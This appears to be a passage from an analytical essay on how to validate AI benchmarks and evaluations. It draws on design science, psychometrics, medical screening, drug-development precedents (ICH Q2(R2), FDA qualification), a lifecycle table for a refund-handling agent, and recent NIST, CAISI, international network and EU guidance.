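- A **context claim** is that the benefit holds in a stated setting, or in several.

One of their examples is a shower meter that displays how much water and energy a person is using. The criterion claim is that people with the meter use less energy than people without it. To support a causal claim about the energy display, researchers could compare the meter with a version without that display, which machine-learning researchers call an *ablation study*. A context claim might be that the meter also works in hotels, where guests don't pay for the energy.

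All the design science papers that Larsen and colleagues examined made criterion claims, 50% made causal claims, and only 14% made context claims. Some researchers may have had evidence about context without stating a claim, but readers of most of these papers would still not learn where the artefact should work.

A benchmark is also a designed artefact, so the framework can apply to it as well as to the system it measures. For example, a coding benchmark's developers might claim that its scores predict maintainers' decisions better than an older benchmark's do, and that its hidden tests account for the improvement. They could check the second claim by scoring the same patches without those tests. To claim that the scores also predict decisions about a company's private code, they would need evidence from such code.

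Larsen's team tested the framework by consulting likely users and comparing it with published research. Those checks can show that the framework is useful to researchers and covers current practice, but not that researchers who use it make fewer invalid claims.

The 2,418 types could mean that many fields use different names for the same few threats, or that the threats themselves differ. The same name can also have different meanings. For Larsen's team, *external validity* requires evaluation in more than one real setting, and *ecological validity* requires a setting like the one where people will use the artefact. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "external validity" to mean that test results generalise to real-world conditions, which is closer to Larsen's ecological validity. An evaluation could satisfy one definition of external validity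 but not the other, so a general method has to define its terms each time.

### A language model, a face recognition system and a diagnostic tool

The need to keep test cases separate from training data carries over between technologies, but the evaluator has to know what counts as a leak in each field. For a language model that writes software patches, the original fixes have to be kept out of training. For a system that compares travellers' faces with a watchlist, or one that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina, the evaluator has to separate the data by person, because a different photograph of the same face or a photograph of the same patient's other eye would also leak information.

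The formula used earlier to correct for maintainers' imperfect decisions when estimating the share of good patches also applies to medical screening tests, for which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. If a diagnostic tool flags 14% of patients, catches 90% of those with the disease and wrongly flags 5% of those without it, the formula implies that about 11% of the patients have the disease. A tool that catches 90% of advanced cases may catch far fewer early ones, so the evaluator has to estimate the error rates again for each new population of patients, just as for an LLM judge applied to a new model.

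The implications of a score for a decision depend on where and how the system is used. If the diagnostic tool's error rates stay the same, 82% of the people it flags will have the disease in a clinic where 20% of patients have it, compared with only 15% in a general screening programme where 1% have it. For face recognition, the important number is the size of the watchlist. If the system wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, a check against one passport photograph will almost never produce a false match. A search of a list of 100,000 people has a 63% chance of producing at least one, assuming the comparisons are independent.

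The three systems differ most in how clear the right answer is. Whether two photographs show the same person is a fact, although the records may be wrong. Doctors have a definition of the eye disease and can compare the tool's results with a specialist's examination. A language model's reasoning ability has no such reference, and even whether a patch is good depends partly on a project's standards. Methods for sampling and error correction can therefore be reused across the systems, but each system needs an almost entirely new definition of the construct.

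### Constructs belong to their domains

A critic of general methods can argue that the hardest part of validation is always specific to a domain. ImageNet's creators added 90 dog breed classes to make the task harder. Whether this made ImageNet a better test of image classification depends on what people mean by that term, which no statistical procedure can settle. Freiesleben and Zezulka themselves say that the step from benchmarks to a general task relies mostly on conceptual or theoretical arguments.

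An evaluator can at least use a general method to identify which question to put to an expert, and to support claims that don't involve a disputed construct. For example, a clinic that wants to know how often its diagnostic tool's warnings are right needs a sample of its patients and a good reference examination, but it doesn't need a theory of intelligence. General methods work for claims about observable outcomes like this one, but for a claim about reasoning or safety in general, the expert may have to do most of the validation.

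General methods could make definitions worse, because they are easiest to apply to constructs that machines can score. The network warns that automating scoring can favour such constructs over the one the evaluator cares about. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing describes a related trade-off, in which a less rich definition may improve reliability but make the evaluation less informative and so less valid. For example, an evaluator might replace "gives sound medical advice" with "mentions the recommended drug" and get very consistent scores that don't measure whether the advice is sound.

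### Few models, many of them related

Psychometric methods usually assume a large number of independent test-takers. AI models are few, and many share training data, designs or a common ancestor. If the results of $n$ models correlate $\rho$ with each other, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With a correlation of only 0.1, 50 models are worth about 8.5 independent ones, and 100 models are worth about 9.2. The number can never exceed 10, so testing more relatives of the same models would hardly help.

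This is a serious problem for factor analysis, item response models and studies that correlate models' scores with outcomes. It matters much less when the evaluator samples something other than models. A study of the diagnostic tool samples patients, and a thousand patients can provide good evidence about a single tool. A thousand randomly chosen requests can show how often one language model answers that kind of request acceptably. But they can't show that a benchmark ranks models correctly, because that claim is about differences between models. Methods from medicine therefore suit claims about one system better, and psychometric methods need caution even when the number of models looks large.

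### Checklists and compliance

A general method can turn into a form that people fill in after they have decided. The risk consultant Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, argues that organisations can become very good at showing they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk. Managers see a passing score and assume that someone has dealt with the problem. Marks bases this opinion on experience of technology risk assessments and gives no data on how often it happens. But the reviewers of 445 benchmarks often disagreed about the answers to a validity checklist, so a completed form can hide weak evidence.

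Marks wants to know what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose their measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what they left untested. These questions also form a short checklist, so the objection can't be to lists as such, but each question needs more than a "yes" for an answer.

The last step in Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure is a further safeguard because it requires the evaluator to narrow the claim when a condition lacks support. An organisation could record each claim before and after validation. If none of its last 50 validations changed a claim or stopped a release, either its first drafts were unusually careful or the process has become a formality. A reviewer should also start with the weakest step in the argument.

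### Two precedents from drug development

Drug companies already use a general method for validating measurement instruments. ICH Q2(R2), *Validation of Analytical Procedures*, is a guideline covering laboratory procedures for testing drugs. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry, adopted this version in 2023. Validation aims to show that a procedure is fit for its intended purpose.

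A test's purpose determines which evidence a laboratory needs. If the test only identifies a substance, the laboratory has to show *specificity*, the ability to distinguish that substance from others. If it measures how much of an impurity is present, the laboratory also has to show accuracy, precision and the range over which the test works. For accuracy, the guideline recommends at least nine measurements across that range, such as three at each of three concentrations. Precision covers variation between repeated measurements under the same conditions, between days, analysts or equipment, and, where relevant, between laboratories.

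These requirements have rough counterparts in AI evaluation. Specificity resembles freedom from construct-irrelevant variance. The levels of precision resemble variation between repeated runs, between prompts or harnesses, and between organisations that run the same benchmark.

A *platform procedure* is one that works on several similar products without significant changes. Under the guideline, a laboratory that applies an established platform procedure to a new purpose can shorten the validation if it has a scientific justification. After changing a procedure, the laboratory repeats the parts of the validation that the change affects. An AI evaluator could adopt the same rule. For instance, a new output format would require rechecking the scoring script, but experts wouldn't need to review every item again.

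The ICH approach works well in chemistry because a chemist can add a known amount of a substance to a sample and see whether the procedure detects it. Zhu used the same idea to test an LLM judge on answers built from known claims. The approach is therefore a good precedent for validating scoring rules and judges, but a poor one for validating claims about constructs such as legal reasoning, because nobody can add a known amount of legal reasoning to a model.

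The other precedent is the approval of a tool for many users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can qualify a drug development tool, such as a biomarker or a patient questionnaire, for a stated *context of use*. In 2016, for example, it qualified total kidney volume, together with a patient's age and kidney function, to help select patients for polycystic kidney disease trials by identifying those whose kidney function is likely to decline. Any drug developer can then use the qualified tool in that context without proving again that it is suitable. Using kidney volume to show that a drug works would be a different context and would need its own evidence.

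As described earlier, a benchmark's creators pay for an audit that mostly benefits other people. Qualification would help with this problem because a group of AI developers could share the cost of validating one benchmark for one decision, and all of them could then rely on it. Each qualification would also state the context it applies to, which would discourage a company from using a qualification for general knowledge as evidence of medical competence.

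However, unlike a kidney test, an AI benchmark could become less valid once a regulator had qualified it, because developers would have a strong reason to optimise for it and its items might leak. The FDA can withdraw or modify a qualification when the evidence changes, but an AI regulator might have to do so every few months. It could instead qualify a procedure for producing new items, but it would then have to check that each new set measured the same thing as the last.

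Neither precedent shows that general methods would be worth their cost in AI. If a method costs $F$ to develop and saves $s$ each time someone validates an instrument, it pays for itself after $F/s$ instruments. A method that costs \$1 million would break even after 40 instruments if it saved a third of a \$75,000 audit each time, but after 134 if it saved only a tenth. Better decisions could justify the expense sooner. The four premises don't estimate the saving, so they can show that general methods are useful, but not that these methods deserve more money than additional expert reviews or outcome studies.

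### The system's lifecycle and the instrument's

A system and the instrument that measures it change on separate schedules. *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), is an early attempt to cover the instrument's lifecycle. It sets out 46 good practices for benchmarks, from design and implementation through documentation and maintenance to retirement. It also assessed 24 benchmarks and found large differences in quality. Most did not report the statistical significance of their results or make those results easy to replicate.

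Either a benchmark or the model it tested can become outdated first. A company may keep using a model for years after stronger models have saturated a benchmark. The old score is still evidence about that model, but the benchmark no longer helps in choosing its successor. A developer can also update a model overnight, in which case the published score describes a version that has been replaced, even if the benchmark is still sound.

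The claim about the system also changes from phase to phase. The table shows this for a hypothetical AI agent that handles refund requests for a shop.

| Phase | Claim | Evidence needed | What makes earlier evidence lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | An agent could handle these requests well enough to be worth building | A study of past requests and a trial with a prototype | The shop changes the agent's task or chooses a different kind of model |
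| Pre-release testing | This version follows the refund policy in at least 95% of requests | A random sample of recent requests, a checked scoring rule and the harness that the shop will use | The developer changes the model, prompt or tools, or test items leak into training |
| Deployment | It does as well with real customers | A supervised pilot in which staff check a random sample of decisions | Customers phrase requests differently from the test, or staff stop checking |
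| Monitoring | It still does as well as it did at launch | Regular random samples with human labels | The refund policy or the customers change, people learn to exploit the agent, or a provider updates the LLM judge |
| Retirement | A replacement would be better, or the shop no longer needs the agent | Both systems tested on the same recent requests, and a check of what still depends on the old one | The old system's scores come from earlier requests or a different scoring rule |

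The methods for sampling requests and checking scores are much the same in every row. But evidence from one phase often can't be reused in the next, because each phase adds something the previous one left out. For example, a pre-release test can't show how customers will react to the agent, and a good pilot can't show what will happen after the refund policy changes.

Monitoring also needs larger samples than people might expect. Suppose staff check 200 decisions a month and raise an alarm when the error rate is significantly above 5%. If the true rate rises to 8%, they will detect the increase in only about half of months. With 1,000 decisions a month, they would detect it about 97% of the time. Staff who can't check that many could combine several months of data, but would then detect the problem later.

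NIST likewise treats evaluation results as time-bound, because a system's environment can change and some systems keep learning after release. Its outline suggests that evaluation plans may need continuous or regular re-evaluation. NIST also wants reports to explain how the applicability of the results is likely to change over time. An evaluator could do this by publishing a list of events that would require a new test, as in the last column of the table.

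### Official guidance and draft standards

Several official bodies have started to write general guidance. In the United States, most of it comes from NIST, which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Two of the documents have "TEVV" in their names, short for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
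| CAISI's open questions | Blog post | Explains construct validity and asks how evaluators can establish it |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Initial public draft from January 2026, comments closed in March | Practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results |
| TEVV zero draft | Published only as an outline by the end of July 2026 | Plans to define validity and reliability, without prescribing particular methods |
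| TEVV-Athlon (NIST AI 200-2) | Initial public draft from August 2026, comments closed on 6 October | A four-stage method for designing an evaluation |
| International network's best practice | Published in July 2026 | Defines construct and external validity and gives steps for checking a benchmark |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Published in 2025, voluntary | Requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |

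*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a CAISI post by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists unsolved problems, including how people can assess a benchmark's validity from public information and how well tests before release predict a system's performance, risks and effects afterwards. Statistical screening partly addresses the first problem, but evidence linking scores to later outcomes is still limited.

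NIST describes the practices in AI 800-2 as preliminary, and they cover only automated benchmarks. The statistical methods in NIST AI 800-3 complement these practices but can't show that a benchmark's questions measure the intended construct.

A "zero draft" is a proposal that NIST prepares before a standards organisation begins its formal work. The TEVV outline lists validity and reliability among the terms it will define. NIST chose a high-level framework because it thinks the field is changing too fast to standardise specific methods. At the end of July 2026, NIST had published only the outline, but Dunietz reports in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that staff are working on the full text. NIST plans to submit the finished draft to the US committee that takes part in international AI standards, and the wording could change again during that process.

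TEVV-Athlon is the most ambitious attempt at a general method. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as meant to suit statistical models, language models, agents and many other kinds of AI. Marks gives its four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation begins with what it needs to know and ends by asking what the results mean for its decision. This resembles the argument-based approach and should make the framework easy to adapt. But the framework has no standard set of tests, so two organisations could follow it and produce results that can't be compared.

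The network's document is more specific. It recommends that evaluators define the construct, state what they are leaving out, measure the construct's components separately where possible and explain why the tasks and metrics fit the definition. It also recommends trying out prompts on one part of a benchmark and reporting results from another, with 20% to 30% of the items as a starting point for the second part. This keeps the final score independent of the prompt testing but makes it less precise. On a benchmark of 200 items, the second part would have only 40 to 60, and the score of a model that gets half of them right would have a standard error of 6.5 to 7.9 percentage points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more.

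The same document excludes the interpretation of results, tests of agents, and studies of whether AI helps people with a task. Excluding interpretation is a large omission, because an evaluator can follow every step in choosing and running a benchmark and still draw an unjustified conclusion from the result.

The EU Code sets the strongest requirements. According to a footnote in the network's document, model evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Internal validity* here means roughly that a result is correct under the test's own conditions and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. Developers can check for flaws by auditing items and scoring rules, and can show reproducibility by letting others rerun the test. External validity is much harder to demonstrate before release, because a developer has no outcomes from real use to compare with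 the scores. Developers who sign the Code have agreed to demonstrate external validity, which CAISI still lists as an open research question.
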